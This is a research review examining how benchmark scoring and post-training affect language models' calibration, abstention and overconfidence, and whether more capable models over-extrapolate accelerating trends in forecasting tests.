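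Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, give it no credit in their main score. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose data, algorithms and model versions, so the incentive to guess can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmarks.

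The same paper explains why base models need correcting. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, but it would then score lower on most benchmarks. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

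*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, measures how much models can gain by guessing. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

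o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers earned credit, which made even unlikely guesses worthwhile, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, leaving almost none unanswered. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the added guesses were right.

The 2026 paper also tests how the scoring could affect a developer's choices. Four models answered each question twice and gave no final answer if they judged that the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below, calculated from the paper's average scores with and without a one-point penalty, are accurate to about a percentage point.

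| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

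In another condition, the researchers told the models that "I don't know" would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but without the check all four still scored lower on average than if they had never answered. At the 75% level, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. Either the models overestimated their chances or they failed to act on the scoring rule, and the effect is the same for someone relying on the answers.

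*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that ranged from addition to geography, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The larger and more heavily post-trained models answered more questions correctly, but they also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided answering. The avoidant category included replies that missed the question, so not all of the drop in avoidance was a loss of caution. GPT-5-mini has since gone against the trend, leaving 24 times as many questions unanswered as the older o4-mini.

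### Training on checked answers

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models uses problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Consider a model for which answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model gives A with probability $x$ and B otherwise, and earns one point for a right answer, its average reward is

$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x ,$$

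which is highest when $x = 1$. The penalty that developers use to train base models is lowest when $x = 0.6$. So training to predict text preserves the 40% doubt in the model's probabilities, and training to be right removes it. Always answering A is sensible for a model that has to answer. The model could also add that it is only 60% sure, but it would earn the same reward for saying 99%, so this training does nothing to keep the stated figure accurate.

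Developers also need an answer key to assign rewards, so training sets contain few questions whose right answer is that nobody can know, and models get little practice at saying so. AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, offers some direct evidence that reasoning training makes them less willing to decline. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites Damani et al. and Leng et al. for the finding that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning.

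### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the lettered options on part of MMLU, one of the exam collections that Kadavath and colleagues used. The base model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training. Post-training also made GPT-4 much better at rejecting popular misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful while becoming less well calibrated.

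Newer work has narrowed down which part of post-training worsens calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained ones were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

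Their explanation is that learning from example answers uses the same penalty as training a base model. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If all the other answers are counted as one, lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average penalty from 0.70 to 0.67. Training should make such a simple correction. Preference training uses a different objective, which doesn't reward it.

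Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration from the spread of a model's freely written answers. They found that the type of training affected calibration, but scale had little effect. Base models' accuracy was not linked to their calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options.

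The results on reasoning are more mixed. Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than 100% of the 50 samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on primary-school problems and overconfident on competition problems. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict its final answer before it starts writing, which it can't do on a long calculation.

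In LifeEval, reasoning models had almost no overconfidence on average, which is harder to reconcile with the view that reasoning makes models overconfident. The results show that training a model to reason need not make it overconfident about an unforecastable question, at least when the odds are known. They don't show how a base model would have done, because all the models tested had been through post-training.

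### What models say about their confidence

The calibration results for GPT-4 and those of Nakkiran and colleagues concern internal probabilities that users never see. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. For the large models it often was, whether they gave a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2 than for the GPT and Claude models. Claude 2 was much better at stating its confidence than Claude 1. These results suggest that a model whose internal probabilities have lost their calibration may still state useful confidence levels.

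Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got less encouraging results from newer models. They tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, both before and after post-training. They ran the post-trained models with and without the chat format, the hidden markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's, to distinguish its effect from the effect of post-training. The table gives the average ECE on MMLU over the six models.

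| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made calibration worse on every measure, and most of the decline came from the training itself. The models' stated confidence was less well calibrated than their internal probabilities, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues had found. However, Tian and colleagues asked about the answers the models had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence level in each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones.

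In the same study, the larger post-trained model had a lower error on the answer letters than the smaller one in all three families. The error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.24 to 0.14 for Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.25 for Gemma. For stated percentages, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.41 for Llama and from 0.71 to 0.68 for Gemma, but rose from 0.65 to 0.68 for Qwen. Larger models therefore lost less of their internal calibration in post-training, but a user who asked them for a percentage would have seen little of that benefit.

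### Confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that post-trained models report higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They placed the same answer either in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

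The models were more confident in answers attributed to them. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 points by stated percentages and 27 points by phrases. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. The same pattern appeared on school mathematics, on questions about common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with confidence differing by 8, 11 and 22 points.

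Because only one of the four options in each MMLU question is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Moving an answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but some remains.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. In the MMLU test that inference was wrong, because the researchers had placed every option in the model's turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, should have had the opposite effect and made the models more confident in the user's answers.

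Someone who asks a chatbot when a boom will end, gets a year, and then asks "How sure are you?" is in the less favourable condition. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, so the size of the effect on forecasts is unknown. Their check on the totals would still work for forecasts. A boom can end only once, so a model's confidence in the possible years should not add up to more than 100%, and researchers can check this before the boom ends.

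### Developers choose the rewards

The main reply to this view is that it describes the effects of how companies currently train and test their models, not of capability itself. Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue this, treating hallucination as a problem of incentives rather than an inherent defect. Their data support the argument. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini come from the same company and had similar accuracy when told to guess, but one normally declined most questions and the other almost none. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered without being told to, while Gemini 3 Pro left about 1%. Developers can also train models by rewarding them for stating their confidence accurately.

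The reply is convincing about what is possible but less reassuring about what will happen, because a company that trains its models to abstain will fall behind on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. Greater knowledge won't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will always be unanswerable, and a test that scores accuracy will keep rewarding guesses about them.

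The incentive also complicates any study of how confidence changes with capability. If the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index give no credit for abstaining, a model that guesses more will look more capable without any gain in knowledge, as GPT-5-mini did when it gained nearly six points on SimpleQA. The scoring could therefore explain part of any correlation between measured capability and readiness to answer.

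Another objection is that a loss of calibration doesn't necessarily mean a model has become overconfident. A calibrated base model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over the whole calendar and, if it has to write something, name a date. A good assistant would say that it doesn't know, which departs from the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-trained assistant *should* be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense. The drop in calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model gave overconfident advice. The results on stated confidence are better evidence of that.

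### From birthdays to booms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hard questions with knowable answers. Merrill and colleagues, however, used forecasts to compare base and post-trained Llama models.

The arithmetic of guessing applies unchanged to unforecastable questions, since it requires only that a guess has some chance of being right. The argument about raters is probably stronger for these questions, because a rater can't check a forecast before the event. But the 0.16 rise in ECE was measured on exam questions, where the models were right about 70% of the time, so it is a poor guide to how far post-training would raise confidence in a predicted date for a government's fall.

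Base models may also lack the sensible probabilities that, according to the argument, post-training spoils. They are calibrated on trivia because their training text contains many similar questions with answers, so the penalty corrects them when they are too sure. The text has no answers for events after it ends, although past forecasts and their outcomes may help. A base model may therefore already be overconfident about booms before post-training.

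The proposed remedies also don't fully work for unforecastable questions. A model that answered only when more than 75% confident would say "I don't know" when asked for someone's year of death or the result of a coin toss. This avoids false confidence but leaves out the odds. Kalai and colleagues accept that scoring answers only as right, wrong or withheld is too simple to deal with hedged answers. Asking twice and comparing the answers can miss overconfidence. A model that guesses 78 for every young man's age at death would pass, because its answers would match even though nobody could know whether they were right.

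## The view that capable models follow trends too far

A third view concerns forecasts of quantities that grow, such as house prices or infections. More capable models are better at noticing that a series of numbers is accelerating. According to Merrill and colleagues, they then project the acceleration too far, so their forecasts are worse than those of weaker models when the growth stops. This would be a case of inverse scaling, in which more capable models score worse. It is closely related to the question of when a boom will end, because someone in the middle of a boom can see its growth so far but not the event that will stop it.

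### Forecasting a simulated world

Questions about the real future can take months to resolve, and a model may have read the answers to questions about the past. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a test that avoids both problems by using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which rival civilizations found cities, collect taxes and fight wars. Computer-controlled players play out each game. A language model then reads a report of several hundred lines on the world at turn 60, including the history of each civilization's treasury and territory, and forecasts later values at seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. For each value it gives five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so misreading the report doesn't explain their bad forecasts.

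People find the questions hard too. In a small pilot, ten participants answered 24 of them, and their averaged forecast had a CRPS of 0.154 after scaling. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored slightly better, at 0.152.

Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 language models by the Epoch Capabilities Index and by average CRPS, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns ahead and −0.42 at 210 turns, with a 95% interval for the latter from −0.72 to −0.02.

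That interval accounts for chance in which models the researchers tested, but not in which games they generated. The benchmark has only 11 game worlds, and each supplies 30 of the 330 numerical questions at each horizon, so one big war could affect many of the answers.

The researchers also sorted the six kinds of question by whether the quantity often falls, using the games themselves and not the forecasts.

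| Quantity | How often it falls | Correlation at 210 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | By more than 40% from its peak in 91% of worlds | −0.46 |
| Territory | In 35–48% of worlds | −0.36 |
| Population | In 35–48% of worlds | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | In 35–48% of worlds | −0.10 |
| Overall score | Protected from long declines | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | Never | +0.22 |

The signs split as the theory predicts, although only the treasury result is statistically significant on its own. For the four quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and the quality of the 90th percentile dropped from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed roughly flat. More capable models were about as good as weaker ones at allowing for a crash, but they set the upper end of the range much higher.

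### Growth that breaks

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show why this happens. Merrill and colleagues therefore generated 50 artificial epidemics with the SIR model, which divides a population of $N$ people into those who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$). On each day,

$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S I}{N}, \qquad \text{recoveries} = \gamma I .$$

At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the number of infected people multiplies by about $1 + \beta - \gamma$ every day. Growth slows as fewer susceptible people remain. In these epidemics, a public-health intervention also cuts $\beta$ by between 30% and 70% on some day from 70 to 149. The models received only the first 60 days of data, as an unlabeled list of numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. They could not have worked out the date of the intervention from that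 list.

Forecasts of exponential growth are extremely sensitive to when the growth ends. A series that rises by 10% a day would be about 490 million times higher after 210 days, but only 22 times higher if it rose each day by 10% of its *starting* value. A model that assumes exponential growth will last too long can therefore miss by a factor of millions, while the same mistake with linear growth causes a much smaller error.

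On the artificial epidemics, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. On series that grew in a straight line before the same kind of sudden drop, it was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent. An appendix to the paper instead describes the straight-line control as showing no correlation at any horizon, which conflicts with the main text. On either description, the more capable models did worse when a crash followed accelerating growth, but not when it followed straight-line growth.

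Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that continues, because they expected the test to add nothing. It would be a useful control, because it would distinguish a model that forecasts accelerating growth badly from one that forecasts the growth correctly but not its end. The game results favour the second explanation, since more capable models did better at short horizons, when fewer trends had broken. The results from the artificial epidemics are less clear, because the correlation was negative at every horizon.

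### Epidemics, house prices and inflation

The pattern also appeared in historical data, which the models again saw as unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
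| Measles in US states, 1,339 seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles in US states, 1,339 seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
| Measles in US states, 1,339 seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The test on house prices is the most relevant to the question about booms. The models received five years of monthly figures ending in December 2005, shortly before the American housing crash, and forecast three years ahead. But the researchers chose this episode, the hyperinflations and the COVID-19 series because they knew the trend had broken in each. They acknowledge that such data can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

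The measles data don't have this problem. They cover every season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, in every state with adequate records, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. Each series began with 12 weeks of cases, starting at the late-summer low. But the measles result depends on three models from the French company Mistral, which have middling capability scores and forecast unusually well. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. The game result held up better, strengthening to −0.68 when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each release family.

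The results were different for influenza. Merrill and colleagues had predicted beforehand that the effect would not appear in disease data without enough of both accelerating growth and a risk of collapse. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent regional flu seasons and +0.22 on explosive flu years between 1919 and 1951, though only seven models were tested on the explosive years. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Even in the explosive years, the typical overshoot was only about three times, far less than in the worst measles outbreaks.

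### Size, post-training and reasoning

Merrill and colleagues separated the effect of size from that of post-training by comparing four Llama 3.1 models. They gave each model 100 new artificial epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. The table gives the CRPS at 210 steps. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

| | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
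|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.04 |
| 70B, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.25 |
| 405B, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.77 |
| 405B, post-trained | 23,000 | $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 5.77 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse still. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion. It barely changed the median epidemic's error at the smaller size but increased it at the larger. The effect was also greater at more steps. No epidemic had a tenfold increase at 16 steps, but at 90 steps 27% did for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. Post-training hardly affected the forecasts for straight lines.

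This is the report's clearest evidence that size itself can make long-range extrapolation worse, but it doesn't measure stated confidence. The researchers gave each model a list of numbers, without instructions or chat format, let it continue the list ten times, and scored the spread of the continuations. They used this method because base models don't reliably follow instructions to give percentiles, and they accept that the same interaction might not appear when a model does give them. Post-trained models also rarely receive a bare list of numbers in normal use. An error of $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ infections, in a simulated population of at most a million, looks more like a model continuing a numerical pattern than a judgment about an epidemic.

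The evidence that step-by-step reasoning aggravates the problem is weaker. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned at length during the game, compared with −0.42 for all 28. But it was −0.79 among six models that could reason but had reasoning switched off, and neither subgroup result is statistically significant. A more direct test compared Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with and without extended reasoning on 300 measles series each. Reasoning changed their errors at 16 and 20 weeks by less than 5%, though it noticeably improved GPT-5.1's forecasts at 8 and 12 weeks, in the middle of an outbreak.

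### Recognising a crisis and forecasting its end

One could object that nobody should forecast an epidemic from a list of numbers without knowing what they represent. Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with labels. When they named the country and starting date of each COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Labels raised the correlation by 0.86 for house prices, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the artificial epidemics, but made no difference for the hyperinflations.

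The improvement on COVID-19 and house prices may owe less to forecasting skill than it appears to, because when a prompt says that a series shows cases in Italy from early 2020, or house prices in Miami up to 2005, the model's training data may include what happened next. A vaguer label avoids most of this problem. For the measles data, the researchers added one sentence saying that the numbers showed the course of a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. The correlation moved from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks and from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. The more capable models seem to have applied, to some extent, the general knowledge that outbreaks end. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" worked less well. It helped with house prices but left the correlation at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation.

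The hyperinflation result is the most puzzling. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to each country's economy during the period in question, the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Both misses concerned Indonesia in 1993–97, where the currency collapsed only at the end of the period. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the four, identified all 12 episodes. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)" but followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

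The 46 correct answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model could know that prices were exploding without knowing when they stopped. The Brazilian example is stronger evidence, because the model mentioned that the crisis might end but gave that possibility almost no weight in its median. Merrill and colleagues say they will look for the reason inside the networks in a separate paper. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar gap in models that forecast news events and found that a model's forecast was largely fixed before it began to reason. That would explain how a consideration can appear in the written reasoning without changing the number. However, those models gave short answers about events and were not extrapolating prices.

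### What the score penalises

So far "worse" has meant a higher average CRPS, and a higher CRPS can come from very different mistakes. Recall that the pinball loss at the 90th percentile is 0.1 per unit of overshoot and 0.9 per unit of undershoot, and suppose that the outcome is 100. A forecaster who put the 90th percentile at 200 loses

$$0.1 \times (200 - 100) = 10,$$

and one who put it at 20,000 loses

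$$0.1 \times (20{,}000 - 100) = 1{,}990 .$$

One such miss can dominate a model's average loss. Suppose a weaker model has a loss of 10 on each of 100 series, while a stronger one has a loss of 5 on 99 of them and 1,990 on the last. The stronger model does better on all but one series, but its average loss is about 25, compared with 10 for the weaker model. Using ranks for the correlation across models prevents a single terrible model from dominating it, but a few terrible forecasts can still dominate a model's average loss, which determines its rank.

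The loss of 1,990 doesn't show that 20,000 was a bad 90th percentile. Suppose the growth has a probability $q$ of continuing until the quantity reaches 20,000, and otherwise collapses to 100. Stating 200 costs 10 after a collapse and $0.9 \times 19{,}800 = 17{,}820$ if the growth continues. Stating 20,000 costs 1,990 after a collapse and nothing otherwise. The expected losses are equal when

$$10(1-q) + 17{,}820\,q = 1{,}990(1-q),$$

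which gives $q = 0.1$. If the growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing, 20,000 is the better answer, even though it will usually look absurd afterwards.

Testing forecasters only on series that crashed can make the better one look far worse. With $q = 0.2$, a forecaster who states 20,000 has an average loss of 1,592, and one who states 200 has an average loss of 3,572. If a researcher keeps only the collapses, their losses are 1,990 and 10. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes this general problem and illustrates it with forecasts of US inflation and economic growth. The problem applies to the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation results, and to the artificial epidemics, which all turn down by design. It doesn't explain the results from the game and the measles seasons, because the researchers did not select those for crashes.

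### Whether the ranges were overconfident

Merrill and colleagues checked the coverage of the models' percentiles for the four game quantities that can fall and for measles. The first two rows below are averages over the models, and the last two are correlations with capability.

| | Well-calibrated value | Game, 210 turns | Measles, 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the stated median | 50% | 44% | 10% |
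| Outcomes below the stated 90th percentile | 90% | 61% | 21% |
| Capability and coverage of the 90th percentile | – | +0.53 | +0.54 |
| Capability and width of the 10th-to-90th range | – | +0.73 | +0.45 |

The models were overconfident at the top of their ranges because they set their upper estimates too low, which is the opposite of the error the theory might suggest. On measles, 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90th percentile. More capable models gave wider ranges, and their 90th percentiles came closer to covering 90% of outcomes but still fell short. By this measure, they were less overconfident about the upper end than weaker models.

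On average, the models' 90th percentile was above the measles outcome in only about a fifth of cases, so a typical model can't have overshot most of the time. Merrill and colleagues argue that more capable models score worse because they set a high upper percentile, which improves their scores in severe outbreaks but worsens them in the more common mild ones. For this to explain their worse scores, the overshoots must have been rare and very large, or concentrated in some of the models.

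Brier scores also support this view. The researchers used each model's percentiles to calculate the probability it gave to exceeding each of nine thresholds, which ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual measles outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. CRPS covers every threshold, and more capable models did better throughout the range where most outcomes fell, so their worse overall CRPS almost certainly came from outside that range. Little of the difference could come from below it, because case counts can't be negative. The remaining thresholds are higher than nearly any outbreak reached, and a model does badly there only if it gives a substantial probability to an enormous number of cases.

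Some models did follow trends too far. At 16 weeks, the three Mistral models had average errors of around 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged more than 100,000. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average error in the hundreds, though on a smaller set of measles series with labels.

In the game, too, the result depended on the scoring rule. Merrill and colleagues pooled all horizons for the quantities that can fall and scored the same percentiles with both rules. The correlation with capability was −0.51 for CRPS and +0.50 for the Brier score at the middle outcome. Lee and colleagues also found that more capable models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions. However, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that Brier scores did not improve with capability among recent Claude models on prediction markets.

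Epidemic forecasters know that CRPS is sensitive to large numbers. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that targets with large values tend to dominate average scores. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) applies CRPS to the logarithm of case counts, because models often make extreme forecasts while an epidemic is growing exponentially. In the earlier example, using logarithms would reduce the loss to 0.07 for a 90th percentile of 200 and to 0.53 for one of 20,000, so the second loss would be about 8 times the first instead of 199 times.

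Merrill and colleagues reply that CRPS should be sensitive to huge overshoots, because those are the failure they want to detect. They have a point, since a hospital that prepared for 20,000 patients and received 100 would have wasted a lot of money, and a model can always improve its coverage by naming an absurdly high 90th percentile. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that CRPS is less sensitive to occasional bad misses than the logarithmic score, which becomes infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. The right score depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Someone who only wants to know whether house prices will be lower in three years needs a good probability at one threshold, and the more capable models generally did better on questions of that form.

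"Worse forecasts" is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. It shows that, on accelerating series that break, more capable models made worse errors at the upper end of their ranges. It doesn't show that these models were more confident, and their ranges were wider where researchers measured them. Coverage figures would be needed to tell whether the models were overconfident about house prices and hyperinflation, because a median seven million times too high is compatible with overconfidence but also with a range wide enough to include the outcome.

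In the game, capability had essentially no relation to how often outcomes fell below the models' stated 10th percentile (+0.01). For treasuries at the two longest horizons, Lee and colleagues report that about half of outcomes fell below it, when only a tenth should have. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile therefore caught at most about half of outcomes, when it should have caught 80%. The models were badly overconfident that treasuries would hold up, and for someone asking about the end of a boom, this error matters more than one at the upper end of the range.

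### Newer models

The most capable model in these tests was Claude Opus 4.6, and several generations have followed it. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) re-examined tasks that had shown inverse scaling, meaning larger models did worse, and found that performance on many of them recovered as models grew further. Merrill and colleagues saw no sign of a recovery among the models they tested.

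The closest later test, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same game engine. It tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 475 Freeciv worlds. The models again gave five percentiles for future quantities, at horizons of up to 300 turns. This time the more capable models forecast better. The rank correlation between forecasting performance and a general capability index was +0.84 in the main setting, +0.67 when models saw only what one civilization could see, and +0.92 in worlds with different rules.

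Newer models may have learned to handle long horizons, but the scoring could also account for the change. Li and colleagues score treasuries and populations on a logarithmic scale. They also compare each model with a simple extrapolation of the recent trend and limit how bad its score can be in any one world, so one large overshoot can't dominate the average. If the earlier result came mainly from a few extreme forecasts, this scoring would hide it even if the forecasts had not improved. The models also reasoned before answering and received a summary of each civilization's current plans, which may have contributed to the change.

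Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the future anyone could have forecast in the benchmark, by restarting saved games with different random numbers and measuring how far they diverged. They estimate that a forecaster who knew the complete state of the game and all its rules, but not the future random draws, could remove about 68% of the trend forecast's error, with the rest due to chance. The best language model removed 37%, so its errors reflect missing knowledge as well as unforecastable events.

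Another experiment in the same study found a different kind of overreaction. The researchers altered a saved game, for example by destroying a city or adding money to a treasury, and asked the models how the change would affect later turns. In the main setting, all eleven models did worse than a forecaster who always predicted no effect. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions that had the direction right were more than twice the true size. But the more capable models did better on this test too, with correlations between +0.58 and +0.76. They still exaggerated the effects of the changes, but less than weaker models did.

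## What forecasts of real events show

The epidemics and house prices in those tests were from the past, and the game worlds were invented. Real events that haven't happened yet are a more direct test, because no model can have read the outcome. If calibration improves with capability, the best models should be the least overconfident about such events. If training pushes models to commit to an answer, those that reason at length should be the most overconfident. The view about trends has no clear implication here, because nearly all of these tests are about whether something will happen, not how large a number will be.

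### A confidence figure with two meanings

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built a test called KalshiBench from 300 questions on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The questions closed in October and November 2025, after the training data of the five models tested ended. More than a quarter were about sport, and most of the rest were about politics, entertainment, companies and elections. The correct answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning, answered yes or no, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also told it to be calibrated.

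Nel reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which reasoned at far greater length, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The paper's tables don't support a difference of that size. The prompt asked for confidence "that the answer is 'yes'", so a model that answers "no" should normally give a figure below 50%, but most of the models didn't.

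| | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%, so it was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer. The paper's scoring treated "no, 95% sure" as a 95% forecast of "yes". As a result, 33.7% is the share of questions that resolved "yes" among those where GPT-5.2 gave 90% or more, though one table reports it as the share GPT-5.2 got right. Another table lists 27.7% of its answers above 90% confidence as wrong, so about 72% were right.

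Subtracting every figure below 50% from 100% makes the models' confidence comparable. A "no" marked 10%, meaning a 10% chance of yes, then counts as 90% confidence in the answer, as does a "no" marked 90%, meaning 90% sure of no. With this conversion, the published counts give an average confidence for each model within a quarter of a percentage point of the one Nel lists elsewhere in the paper. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy.

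| | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer | Overconfidence (points) | Published Brier score | Re-estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
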